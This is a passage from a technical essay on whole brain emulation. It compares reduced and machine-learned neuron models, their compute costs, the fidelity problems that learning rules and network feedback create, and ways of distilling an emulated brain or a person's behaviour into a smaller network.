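The first claim is uncontroversial. The atoms in a laser exchange energy with an electromagnetic field in vast numbers, but equations for how each mode of the light grows and decays are enough to predict the beam. In a computer, the currents differ slightly from one transistor to the next, but each circuit restores its output to a clean 0 or 1, so the differences never accumulate. An emulator of an old computer can therefore work with the bits alone.

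Turbulence is the counterexample, because large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, leaving no gap between the scales. Sandberg and Bostrom say that large-scale prediction is then impossible without simulating the entire microscale. This is a little too strong, since weather models use rough averages for small eddies and still forecast several days ahead. Beyond that, they still produce plausible weather, but not the weather that actually occurs. The requirement for an emulation is similar. Its history may differ from the one the original would have had, but its skills, memories and character must stay as the detailed model would have kept them.

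The main disagreement is over the second claim. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so very small disturbances can spread. This counts more against models that track only the average activity of groups of neurons than against models that keep every neuron but leave out its molecules, because the latter still include individual spikes. A few ion channels can determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires, but channels already open and close partly at random, and the brain works despite this.

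The gap might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths could replace the detailed chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that the activity of minicolumns, small vertical groups of cortical neurons, is all that matters. They conclude that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no gap. The level of detail can vary within an emulation. For example, an emulator of an old computer can run arithmetic directly on the new processor while still simulating the electronics behind an analogue video effect.

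In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) call detailed biophysical simulation highly inefficient, but warn that more abstract models may miss crucial details that nobody can identify in advance. That is one reason to expect early emulations to be more detailed than mature ones.

### The cell and its job

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect that a model of a brain cell can be simpler than the cell itself. The model only has to do what the cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. Most of a cell's machinery serves other purposes, such as reproduction and defence, and a model can omit it. In the parts of the brain that researchers have managed to emulate, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, what the cells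 do for the brain looks fairly simple.

Hanson was arguing against people who expected ordinary AI long before brain emulation. Hanson thought this committed them to the view that a model able to replace a whole brain could be simpler than a model able to replace one of its cells. That could be true only if evolution had built intelligence in a needlessly complicated way, out of cells whose complexity no clever modelling could reduce. Ordinary AI has since advanced much further than brain emulation, but its engineers did this without reproducing any brain, so their success is little evidence of how complicated a neuron's job is.

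A better objection is that evolution had no reason to keep a neuron's signalling separate from its housekeeping. In the doctoral thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) observes that an engineer who ignores the boundaries between components can always build a more efficient device. If natural selection did the same, some apparent housekeeping may be part of the computation. Beniaguev still leans towards Hanson's side, because organisms made of separable parts can improve each part independently and so adapt faster. The spike, a standard all-or-nothing signal, looks like the kind of interface this process would produce. Beniaguev calls these ideas loosely grounded hunches, which seems fair. Hanson's evidence also has a weakness, since researchers probably succeeded first with the early stages of sight and hearing because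 those were the easiest.

Researchers can measure how complicated a neuron's computation is by looking for the smallest model that reproduces it, whereas general arguments won't settle the question.

### Fewer compartments

The direct way to simplify a neuron model is to divide it into fewer compartments. Most tests use the layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron with one long dendrite rising towards the brain's surface and several short ones around the cell body. The usual model of this cell, which Etay Hay and colleagues published in 2011, is based on rat neurons.

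Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, describe a program called Neuron_Reduce, which replaces each branching dendrite with one unbranched cylinder. It chooses the cylinder by transfer impedance, a measure of how strongly a current at one place affects the voltage at another. If a current I enters the dendrite at point x and changes the voltage at the cell body by V, then

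Z(x) = V / I

A point close to the cell body has a high transfer impedance and a remote tip has a low one. In general Z depends on how fast the current oscillates, but the values for a steady current turned out to work best. For a steady current, a cylinder obeys

Z(near end) = R / tanh L, Z(far end) = R / sinh L

so that

cosh L = Z(near end) / Z(far end)

Here L is the cylinder's electrical length and R depends on its diameter. The program calculates both impedances for the original dendrite, using the electrically most distant tip as the far end, then solves for L and then for the diameter. If a current at that tip has a fifth of the effect of a current beside the cell body, cosh L is 5 and L is about 2.3.

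Every synapse and ion channel then moves to the point on the cylinder with the same transfer impedance as its original position. Synapses that end up in the same compartment share one set of equations, but each still activates at its own times.

Amsalem and colleagues reduced a layer 5 cell from 642 compartments to 50 and gave both versions 10,000 randomly active synapses. The detailed cell fired 11.8 times a second and the reduced one 11.3 times. The two scored 0.8 on an index of how well their spikes coincide, where 1 is perfect. Simulating 50 seconds of activity took 2,906 seconds with the detailed cell and 69 with the reduced one, a 42-fold speed-up. Across different cells and numbers of synapses, the speed-up ranged from 40- to 250-fold.

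The match was poor when the cell fired slowly and its synapses had NMDA receptors. These receptors pass current only if the chemical signal has arrived and the local voltage is already raised, so a synapse's effect depends on whether nearby synapses are active. The match was much better above about seven spikes a second, but cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second on average.

The program preserves each synapse's effect on the cell body but not the voltage at the synapse. Each compartment of the cylinder represents roughly the average of several branches, so a strong local event on one branch disappears. Amsalem and colleagues say that anyone who needs to keep such events should model the whole tree. In a test with twelve synapses on one branch, the reduced cell's response also peaked too high, by 1.7 millivolts without NMDA receptors and 4.8 with them. Bias in one direction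 is dangerous, but this bias was nearly constant and might be easy to correct. Subtracting each model's response to a reference sequence reduced the average difference with NMDA receptors to 0.35 millivolts.

*The Neural Analysis Toolkit Unifies Semi-Analytical Techniques* (Wybo, 2026) presents NEAT, a program that does more to preserve what happens within the dendrites. The user picks the sites that matter. NEAT calculates how a steady current at each site affects the voltage at every other site, then fits a small set of compartments to reproduce these effects. It repeats the fit for each type of ion channel at up to sixteen states of activity, so that the reduced cell also behaves properly away from rest. For the same layer 5 cell, NEAT's reduced model needed about a tenth of the compartments and a similar fraction of the running time. Bursts of spikes came at the right times in every comparison,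 although the exact shape of the slower calcium spikes in the dendrites sometimes differed.

Both programs make a similar cut in the number of compartments, about tenfold. The rest of Neuron_Reduce's speed-up comes from letting synapses share equations.

Some neurons allow a more drastic reduction. Du, Sorensen and Cox (2014), in *Model reduction of strong-weak neurons*, started from a simplified model of the locust neuron that detects approaching objects. The model is shaped like a rake, with 20 tines that gather inputs and a handle that fires. The voltage in the tines stays close to rest, so nearly linear equations describe it, and three variables were enough to predict what reached the handle. For the handle, Du and colleagues recorded the voltage along its length during a spike and found that three spatial patterns, added in varying proportions, reproduced almost all of it. They then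 tracked the three proportions and calculated the ion channels at only three points.

The reduced cell had 8 compartments instead of 879, ran more than 20 times faster and misplaced the critical events by less than 0.1 milliseconds. But the method depends on dendrites that generate little activity of their own. A pyramidal cell's dendrites produce calcium spikes and NMDA-driven events, so most of the cell would count as the difficult part.

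### Trained copies of a neuron

One can also ignore the neuron's anatomy and train an artificial neural network to predict its output. Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did this in work first published in 2021, which forms the thesis's opening chapter. They simulated more than 200 hours of the detailed layer 5 cell's activity under random input. They then trained the network to predict, from the incoming spikes, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired in each millisecond.

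To check their method, they first copied a simple point neuron, which needed a network with only one hidden unit. The layer 5 cell was much harder to copy. The first network that met their standard had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. After training 75 networks of different sizes on this cell, they concluded that a good copy needed five to eight layers.

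Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed them and adjusted the input so that the cell fired as often as before, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did equally well and needed only 43 milliseconds of history. A real brain can't do without these receptors, so a simplified neuron has to reproduce their effects, which Neuron_Reduce also had trouble doing.

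The network is less accurate than its AUC of 0.991 suggests. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each spike. At an AUC of 0.991, about nine of them on average score higher than the millisecond with the spike. Many of these are probably right next to the spike, where a mistake only shifts its timing, but a network with this score can still produce a noticeably different spike train.

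To test whether such differences matter, an operator could run the detailed neuron twice on the same input, with different random failures at its synapses. If the copy differs from each run no more than the two runs differ from each other, its errors are within the brain's own noise, at least over short periods.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the seven-layer network was large because its design suited the task badly. It has no memory, so it has to work out the neuron's condition afresh from the recent input at every step. Their alternative carries a set of memory values forward and lets each fade at its own rate. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, write the update as

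mₜ = λ ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) ⊙ MLP([sₜ, mₜ₋₁]), λⱼ = e^(−Δt/τⱼ)

The list m holds the memory values, and s is the current input from the synapses. MLP is a small ordinary neural network that uses both to compute proposed new memory values. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each λⱼ is the fraction of memory value j that remains after a step of length Δt. With a time constant τ of 25 milliseconds and steps of one millisecond, 96% remains. A weighted sum of the memory values then gives the probability of a spike. The 2023 version also multiplies the proposed update by a constant, which lets the memory change quickly around a spike.

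This model passed the same accuracy threshold with about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about 10 million in the seven-layer network. A variant that first adds up neighbouring inputs on each stretch of dendrite passed with 8,104, and a smaller version of it passed with 5,329. Between 10 and 20 memory values were necessary. The variant did worse when Spieler and colleagues assigned inputs to branches without regard to their real positions, so it can be this small partly because it uses information about the neuron's shape.

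They also fitted a standard leaky point neuron. It scored only 0.912, and its voltage errors were more than three times those of the 5,329-parameter model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because they suspect the fitted neuron never reached its threshold. Even so, it would be rash to assume that point neurons can replace layer 5 cells one for one.

This result supports Hanson's guess fairly well. The signalling of one of the most complicated cells in the cortex can be modelled with 8,104 numbers, more than half of which are just weights for its synapses. However, the model covers only signalling, with synapses that never change.

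### What the speed-ups are worth

Beniaguev reports that the seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartment model. Dividing the computation an emulation needs by 2,000, or by Neuron_Reduce's 42, would be a mistake. The table compares the arithmetic each model requires, using the earlier figure of 690 operations per millisecond for a compartment and assuming two operations per parameter per millisecond for the trained copies.

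| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 cell, 642 compartments | 4.4 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Seven-layer copy, 10 million parameters | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Neuron_Reduce, 50 compartments | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory, 8,104 parameters | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Baseline neuron, 5 compartments | 3.5 × 10⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
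| Simple point neuron | 4 × 10³ to 4 × 10⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

By this count, the seven-layer copy needs nearly 6,000 times as much arithmetic as the baseline neuron. A brain built from such copies would need over a hundred times the computing of the whole brute-force simulation, synapses included. The copy may even need more arithmetic than the 642-compartment cell it imitates. The count for that cell leaves out its synapses, and a real simulation uses more kinds of ion channel and often shorter time steps, so the true gap is smaller and might vanish. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with a 2,000-fold saving in arithmetic. Beniaguev attributes the speed-up partly to GPUs, which are very good at running neural networks, and adds that the group made no thorough comparison across hardware or software. An emulation that ran on GPUs from the start would already have that benefit.

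Neuron_Reduce's 42-fold gain comes partly from cutting a neuron from 642 compartments to 50, but the baseline has only five, so it already includes that saving and more. The gain also comes partly from letting synapses share equations. The running totals in an event-driven simulation use the same trick, so multiplying the two gains would count it twice. Sharing equations also helps most when a neuron has very many synapses. The tests used 10,000 or more, while the baseline allows about 2,000.

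The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron is the most useful of the trained copies, although it takes almost five times as much computation as the baseline neuron. Keeping running totals for each branch could roughly halve that, because the totals would do most of the synapse weighting. Its dendrites behave like those of the 642-compartment cell but take about a twenty-seventh of the computation. This matters a great deal if five compartments are too few.

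Not every neuron needs such a complex model. As Beniaguev notes, most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and many of those are tiny cells with a handful of inputs. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. Using the 8,104-parameter model for all of them would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If point neurons were good enough elsewhere, the total would be slightly below the baseline's compute for neurons, with much better modeling of cortical dendrites. A large reduction in compute requires point neurons in most of the cortex as well. The layer 5 results give little reason to expect that to work, though smaller cortical cells may be easier to simplify.

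Training time is a practical obstacle. Spieler and colleagues needed up to a day on one GPU to train each model. Even at an hour per neuron, fitting 16 billion neurons separately would take a million GPUs nearly two years. An operator would more likely train one model for each of the several hundred types of neuron and give it the individual cell's shape as an input, or use a formula-based method such as Neuron_Reduce, which needs no training. Nobody has shown that one trained model can cover all the cells of a type.

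### Errors in a connected brain

Almost all of these tests involve one neuron at a time. The experimenter supplies the input, so the neuron's errors don't affect what it receives next. Amsalem and colleagues fed their reduced cell activity from a simulated cortical circuit, and it scored 0.71 for coincident spikes, but the circuit never received the cell's output. In a brain made entirely of reduced cells, each neuron's errors would enter its neighbours' input and eventually return to it.

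A simple calculation shows what feedback can do. Suppose a group of neurons has activity r, receives an outside input I and feeds a fraction g of its activity back to itself. If simplification adds a small bias b, then

r = I + g r + b, so r = (I + b) / (1 − g)

The bias b changes the activity by b / (1 − g), where g is the feedback gain. This change is ten times the original error when g is 0.9, and a fifth of it when the feedback is inhibitory and g is −4. The cortex has plenty of both excitatory and inhibitory feedback, so errors may shrink in one pattern of activity and grow in another. An accurate average firing rate would not show which patterns had drifted.

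*Finite-state Markovian surrogates for long-time neuronal state distributions and firing rates* (Wang, Tao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of a detail that looks dispensable until neurons are connected. Its method tracks what share of a population is in each possible state, rather than simulating individual neurons, and calculates the firing rate from that. For a single neuron with steady random input, the median error in firing rate was 7%. The researchers then simulated networks of 300 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons and varied how quickly the current from each spike faded. The simplest version of the method, which replaces the synaptic input with a constant average, predicted nearly the same firing rate every time, although the rates in the full simulations varied widely. The speed of fading cancels out of the average, but it affects the timing of the input neurons give one another.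 A second version, which lets the average input vary over time, had small errors in most cases.

The best-known comparison at the scale of a brain area is more hopeful. In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute built two versions of a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with the same wiring, one using branching, biophysically detailed neurons and the other using point neurons. After tuning, the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates.

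That is good evidence that point neurons can reproduce the overall activity of a piece of cortex, but weaker evidence that they could replace the neurons in a particular animal's brain and preserve its responses, because tuning can make up for what the neurons lack. Adorante and colleagues found a related trade-off in artificial networks that recognise spoken digits. When the neurons were simple, the networks did better if each neuron received neighbouring sound frequencies rather than a random selection. With the most complex neurons, this advantage disappeared. Wiring and neuron complexity can therefore compensate for each other. An emulation has to keep one person's wiring and synaptic strengths, so it has much less freedom to compensate for simpler neurons.

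### Rules for learning

The most serious objection to simplified neurons is that a model can predict a neuron's spikes very well today and still change its synapses in the wrong way as it learns. Small chemical differences affect the mind. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, alters perception within minutes. A night without sleep makes it harder to form new memories. People with only one working copy of SYNGAP1, a gene whose protein helps regulate the strengthening of synapses, usually have an intellectual disability. If the rules for changing synapses are this sensitive, an emulation may need to include detail below the level of the cell, and every model in the table would be too coarse.

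Part of this objection mistakes constants for processes that have to be simulated. A gene variant may change the rate at which synapses strengthen, but the variant stays the same throughout a person's life, so the emulation needs the right rate, not a running simulation of the protein. Similarly, a drug that blocks a receptor can often be modeled by lowering that receptor's current. Finding the right constants for each person makes measurement harder, but using them adds almost no computation to the emulation.

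The local voltage is a harder problem. In many accounts of plasticity, calcium inside the synapse decides whether it grows stronger or weaker. A model by Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel, which Beniaguev reproduces, describes a synapse's strength by a number ρ between 0 and 1:

τ dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ)(ρ* − ρ) + γₚ(1 − ρ)Θ[c − θₚ] − γ_d ρ Θ[c − θ_d] + noise

Here c is the calcium concentration, and Θ is 1 when the expression in its brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes ρ towards 0 if ρ is below ρ* and towards 1 if it is above. The second term strengthens the synapse while calcium is above the threshold θₚ, and the third weakens it while calcium is above the threshold θ_d.

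How much calcium enters depends on the dendrite's shape, its ion channels and the activity of nearby synapses. An inhibitory synapse that acts at the right place and time can prevent a neighbouring synapse from changing. Beniaguev concludes that it may make little sense to study plasticity apart from the dendrites. Yet the trained copies predict only what happens at the cell body, and Neuron_Reduce averages the voltages of different branches. Either could reproduce the spikes but still give the synapses the wrong calcium. NEAT is better suited to this because it preserves the voltage at chosen sites and, in its latest version, calcium dynamics as well. But keeping more sites makes the model slower, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of compartments.

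A trained copy could also predict the calcium at each synapse. Doing so would require a bigger network and far more training data, and the copy would have to stay accurate as the synapses changed. Other parts of the neuron change too. Beniaguev cites experiments in which the potassium channels of a whole dendritic branch adapted to activity, and thinks all ion channels probably do so under rules that nobody yet knows.

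The usual reply is that slow processes need only rare updates, so even elaborate chemistry can be cheap. Over a period T in which ρ barely moves, one step can replace the equation:

Δρ ≈ (T/τ) [−ρ(1 − ρ)(ρ* − ρ) + γₚ(1 − ρ)aₚ − γ_d ρ a_d]

where aₚ and a_d are the fractions of the period that calcium spent above each threshold. The step costs the same whether T is a second or a minute. Suppose that each of the 170 trillion synapses had 100 slow chemical quantities, each needing ten operations per update. Updating them once a second would take 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than half as much as the whole event-driven emulation without plasticity. Once a minute, it would take about 3 × 10¹⁵, or 1%.

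So the reply is right about the slow chemistry, but the simulation must still follow the fast signals that drive it. The average calcium level isn't enough, because a synapse doesn't change if calcium stays at half the threshold, but does change if calcium spends a quarter of the time at twice the threshold and the rest at zero, which gives the same average. The computer has to work out aₚ and a_d from voltages that vary over milliseconds, which is why calcium may need 100 or even 1,000 updates a second.

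Memory is also a problem. Storing 100 slow quantities per synapse at two bytes each would take 34 petabytes, more than six times the memory needed for the synapses themselves at 32 bytes each. If the slow quantities need updating only every hour or so, most of them could be kept in cheap, slow storage. Quantities that describe a whole neuron, such as the activity of its genes, need far less memory because there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

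The first term of Graupner and Brunel's equation pulls each synapse back to 0 or 1, much as a logic circuit restores its bits, so a small error in ρ fades unless the synapse is close to ρ*. If real synapses store long-term memories this way, existing memories would survive a slightly inaccurate model, but nobody knows how many synapses do. The term also wouldn't correct errors in the rules for changing synapses. A model whose calcium ran a little high at every synapse could still drift over the years towards a different personality.

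Only a long test could detect such an error. Amsalem and colleagues hope that reduced neurons will make it possible to simulate slow processes such as plasticity, which take too much computation to study with detailed neurons. But checking that the reduced neurons learn correctly requires running the detailed version for as long as the errors take to appear. At the prices worked out earlier, a year of the event-driven baseline costs about $700 million, and a version with full dendrites would cost more. A research group could not afford this, but an AI that planned to run billions of minds would need to pay it only for a modest sample of people, provided that the rules of learning are similar enough from one brain to the next.

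## Training a smaller network to imitate an emulated brain

Trained copies of single neurons save little computation because a brain would need one for every neuron. The same method can imitate something larger, such as a brain region or a whole person, without needing a separate part for each cell. The method, which engineers call distillation, trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal signals of a larger system (the teacher), which here would be a detailed emulation.

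### How distillation works

Let T(x) be the teacher's response to a situation x, and S(x; θ) the student's, where θ stands for all the student's adjustable numbers. A loss function measures how far apart the two are, averaged over many situations:

L(θ) = average of d(T(x), S(x; θ))

Training runs the teacher and the student on the same situation, calculates the loss, and shifts each number in θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After enough repetitions, the student's responses come close to the teacher's, at least in situations like those the student trained on.

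The measure of difference, d, determines what the student learns. For a voltage, it can be the squared error. For spikes, the student usually predicts an average count λ, and d is larger when the true count k is less probable under that prediction. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, using the negative log probability of k gives d = λ − k log λ, plus a term that doesn't depend on the student.

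A teacher language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The student can learn from all of these probabilities, which contain much more information than the one token the teacher picks. People don't provide such probabilities, so to find out how likely an emulated person was to give a different answer, the operator would have to return the emulation to the same saved state and ask again many times, with different random noise.

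*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares distillation with ordinary training on data. Distillation was more efficient only if the training budget stayed below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. For an emulated person, the only alternative would be training on diaries and recordings, which is not a serious rival to distillation. Whether the teacher has other uses still matters, because running it is the main expense.

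### Three things to imitate

An operator could train a student network to imitate one brain region at a time, while still simulating the rest of the brain in full detail. The computer records every spike that enters or leaves the region, and the student learns to produce the outgoing spikes from the incoming ones. It only has to produce spikes for neurons whose axons leave the region. If something goes wrong, the operator knows which region's copy caused it.

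A second possibility is to train one model on the activity of the whole brain to predict each state from earlier ones. Mineault and colleagues describe such a plan, in which a model learns from both recorded brain activity and behaviour, then controls a virtual body. A model much smaller than the brain can't track every neuron, so it would have to predict a summary, such as the average activity of each of a hundred million groups of neurons.

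The third target is outward behaviour alone. The student receives what the person sees and hears, and learns to say and do what the person would.

The three targets differ enormously in how much the student can learn from each second of the teacher's activity. A neuron that fires once a second on average, with spikes timed to the millisecond, can convey at most about 11 bits a second, so 86 billion neurons can convey at most about 10¹² bits a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an estimate of 5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, but that figure counts each spike again at every synapse that processes it, and the repetitions would teach the student nothing new.

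The whole-brain summary has a hundred million groups of about 860 neurons each. A group's spike count over a hundredth of a second contains at most 3.6 bits, so all the groups provide at most about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits a second.

Behaviour provides far less information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews the estimates, including one by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second while behaviour expresses about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. That includes which key someone presses, but presumably not how hard. Speech transmits about 39 bits a second if one ignores context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word of a conversation was, given the words before it, and found about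 13 bits a second. That figure is more relevant for a student network already trained on English.

The table compares these rates with the 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bits that one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses would occupy.

| What the student imitates | Bits per second of the teacher's life | Time to supply one byte per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Every region, spike by spike | 10¹² | 23 minutes |
| Summary of whole-brain activity | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10 hours |
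| Conversation | 13 | 3.3 million years |

The first two times are far too short, because neurons' spikes are highly correlated and a memory that stays inactive for 23 minutes leaves hardly any trace in them. The last is too long, because a student that only has to behave like someone doesn't need to recover every synapse. Behaviour may also contain more than 13 bits. In a reply to Zheng and Meister, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the low limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. But recordings of how someone keeps their balance would reveal little about their childhood or opinions. Even with generous corrections, a student that is given only someone's behaviour will have to get most of its knowledge elsewhere, mainly from what people have in common.

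### How small the student could be

Carlsmith's report, written for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does. It uses four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance, often by allowing a few operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.
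- The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up by size. Hans Moravec's version goes from 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina to 10¹⁴ for the brain.
- The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.
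- The communication method compares traffic between neurons with traffic inside computers. Carlsmith did not vet these estimates.

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

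An event-driven emulation that updates its calcium 100 times a second needs 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A student running at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 450 times less compute than that, and 14,000 times less than a brute-force simulation. But with 170 trillion synapses that each receive one spike a second, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows only six operations per spike, with nothing left over for the neurons. Carlsmith's figure therefore depends on the assumption that very simple synapses are good enough, and doesn't show that they are.

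The estimate also concerns tasks, which Carlsmith defines as relationships between inputs and outputs, such as solving a software problem within an hour, reviewing a scientific paper or answering competition questions in mathematics. A system could do all of these without having a particular person's memories. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out consciousness and continuity with a particular person. Answering questions exactly as a certain woman would is also a relationship between inputs and outputs, and her own brain manages it, so the figure might apply to a behavioural copy of her. But Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs, and memory is the main limit on an efficient emulation. Carlsmith also doesn't ask how hard it would be to create the software, and notes that training a network takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network needed about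 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and 10¹⁹ to train.

Current AI models run on much less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the rule for a language model is two operations per token for each active parameter, plus further operations for consulting earlier text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation for a model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports an output of 62 tokens a second and places the model just behind the best closed models of that summer on many benchmarks. That gives

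2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 62 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

before the operations for earlier text, which can add considerably to the total when the text is long. This is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It is also almost exactly a millionth of the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that brute-force simulation needs. Running a person for a millionth of the brute-force cost would thus mean fitting that person into roughly the computing that one stream of a good language model used in 2026.

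Kimi K3 shows only that a great deal of skilled intellectual work can be done with that much computing, because it is not a copy of any person. It also doesn't have to control a body or remember a lifetime of its own.

The student network could also need less memory. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, while an emulation with plasticity needs 5.4 petabytes. The surveys behind the figure of 10 bits a second include memory tasks. A person who formed lasting memories at that rate for 16 hours a day over 80 years would accumulate about 2 gigabytes. This is surely too low, since deliberate memorising leaves out skills, faces and learned fears, but even a thousand times as much would be a small fraction of the space the synapses occupy. A student that stores memories efficiently could therefore need less than the one byte per synapse required by any model that keeps every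 synapse.

Trained networks also suit existing AI chips, because most of their work is dense matrix multiplication. In theory, a student network that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would run on about one H100. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A student would probably benefit from such gains, but a simulation of scattered spikes might not.

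### Copies of circuits and of visual cortex

No emulated brains exist, so no one has distilled one. The nearest experiment to the region-by-region approach is a small one by Liu, Mavor-Parker and Barry (2022), in *Functional Connectome*. They built artificial teacher networks with some features of real circuits. Each had 16 inputs, four layers of 256 units and 16 outputs. The units responded to their input in different ways, and the researchers deleted half the connections at random. The most complex teacher also had feedback, connections that skipped layers, and inhibition between neighbours. The student networks trained on 10,000 examples.

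The student's squared error was 0.11 for the simplest teacher, compared with 0.75 for always guessing the average. For the most complex teacher, the best student's error was 0.22 against a baseline of 0.76, so it missed nearly 30% of the variation. Both teachers that included feedback were noticeably harder to copy, which is discouraging because the brain has a lot of feedback.

Liu and colleagues also trained a student network to imitate a model of the hippocampus in which 100 cells that respond to walls drive 10 place cells, each of which fires in a particular part of a room. They tested the student in rooms it had not been trained on, some stretched and some with new barriers, and report that it generalised well. But the student had six hidden layers of 256 units, with about 356,000 connections, compared with 150 connections in the teacher. The experiment shows that a network can imitate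 a circuit, but gives no evidence that doing so takes less computation.

The best-known example for real brain tissue is a model of the mouse's visual cortex. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the animals watched videos. The model has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to compute what it can see. Another takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert it is. A large core turns their outputs into visual features, and a small readout for each neuron combines these features to predict that neuron's activity. The Poisson loss described above outperformed squared error by 9.6%.

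The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts to new mice. Models with the shared core needed under 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse to reach an accuracy of 0.65, while models trained from scratch needed over an hour. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation that the neurons' noise allows. The models also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns that were absent from the training videos.

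A score of 0.65 leaves more than half of the predictable variation unexplained, since the explained share is roughly the square of the correlation. In another set of experiments, with a shared core and a typical recording of about 42 minutes, scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Those scores are good for such noisy, brief recordings, but models this accurate could not replace a piece of brain. An emulation would remove some of the shortfall by providing complete, noiseless recordings of any length the operator chose.

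More data would not necessarily make a student compute its predictions the way the brain does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined this model's internal activity and found that it processes stimuli differently from the mouse, although it predicts the mouse's responses reasonably well. The paper calls the model only a "partial digital twin". *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) treats this mismatch as a general weakness, because many different internal computations can produce the same predictions. The mismatch might not matter to an operator who needs only a region's output. But the brain also changes the region's synapses with experience, and a student that computes the output differently has no corresponding synapses to change.

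Regions far from the senses may be harder to imitate. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) fitted similar models to monkey neurons and kept only the neurons whose responses the models predicted with a correlation above 0.4. In the first visual area of the cortex, 84% of neurons passed, but only 52% did in V4, a later area. Wang and colleagues found no such decline across the mouse's visual areas. The two experiments differ in species and method, so the question is open, and neither covered the parts of the brain that handle plans or autobiographical memory.

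### Language-model copies of people

Researchers have tried the behaviour-only approach on living people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's answers, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions whose answers they had withheld. A revised version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5.

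| Who or what answered the General Social Survey | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

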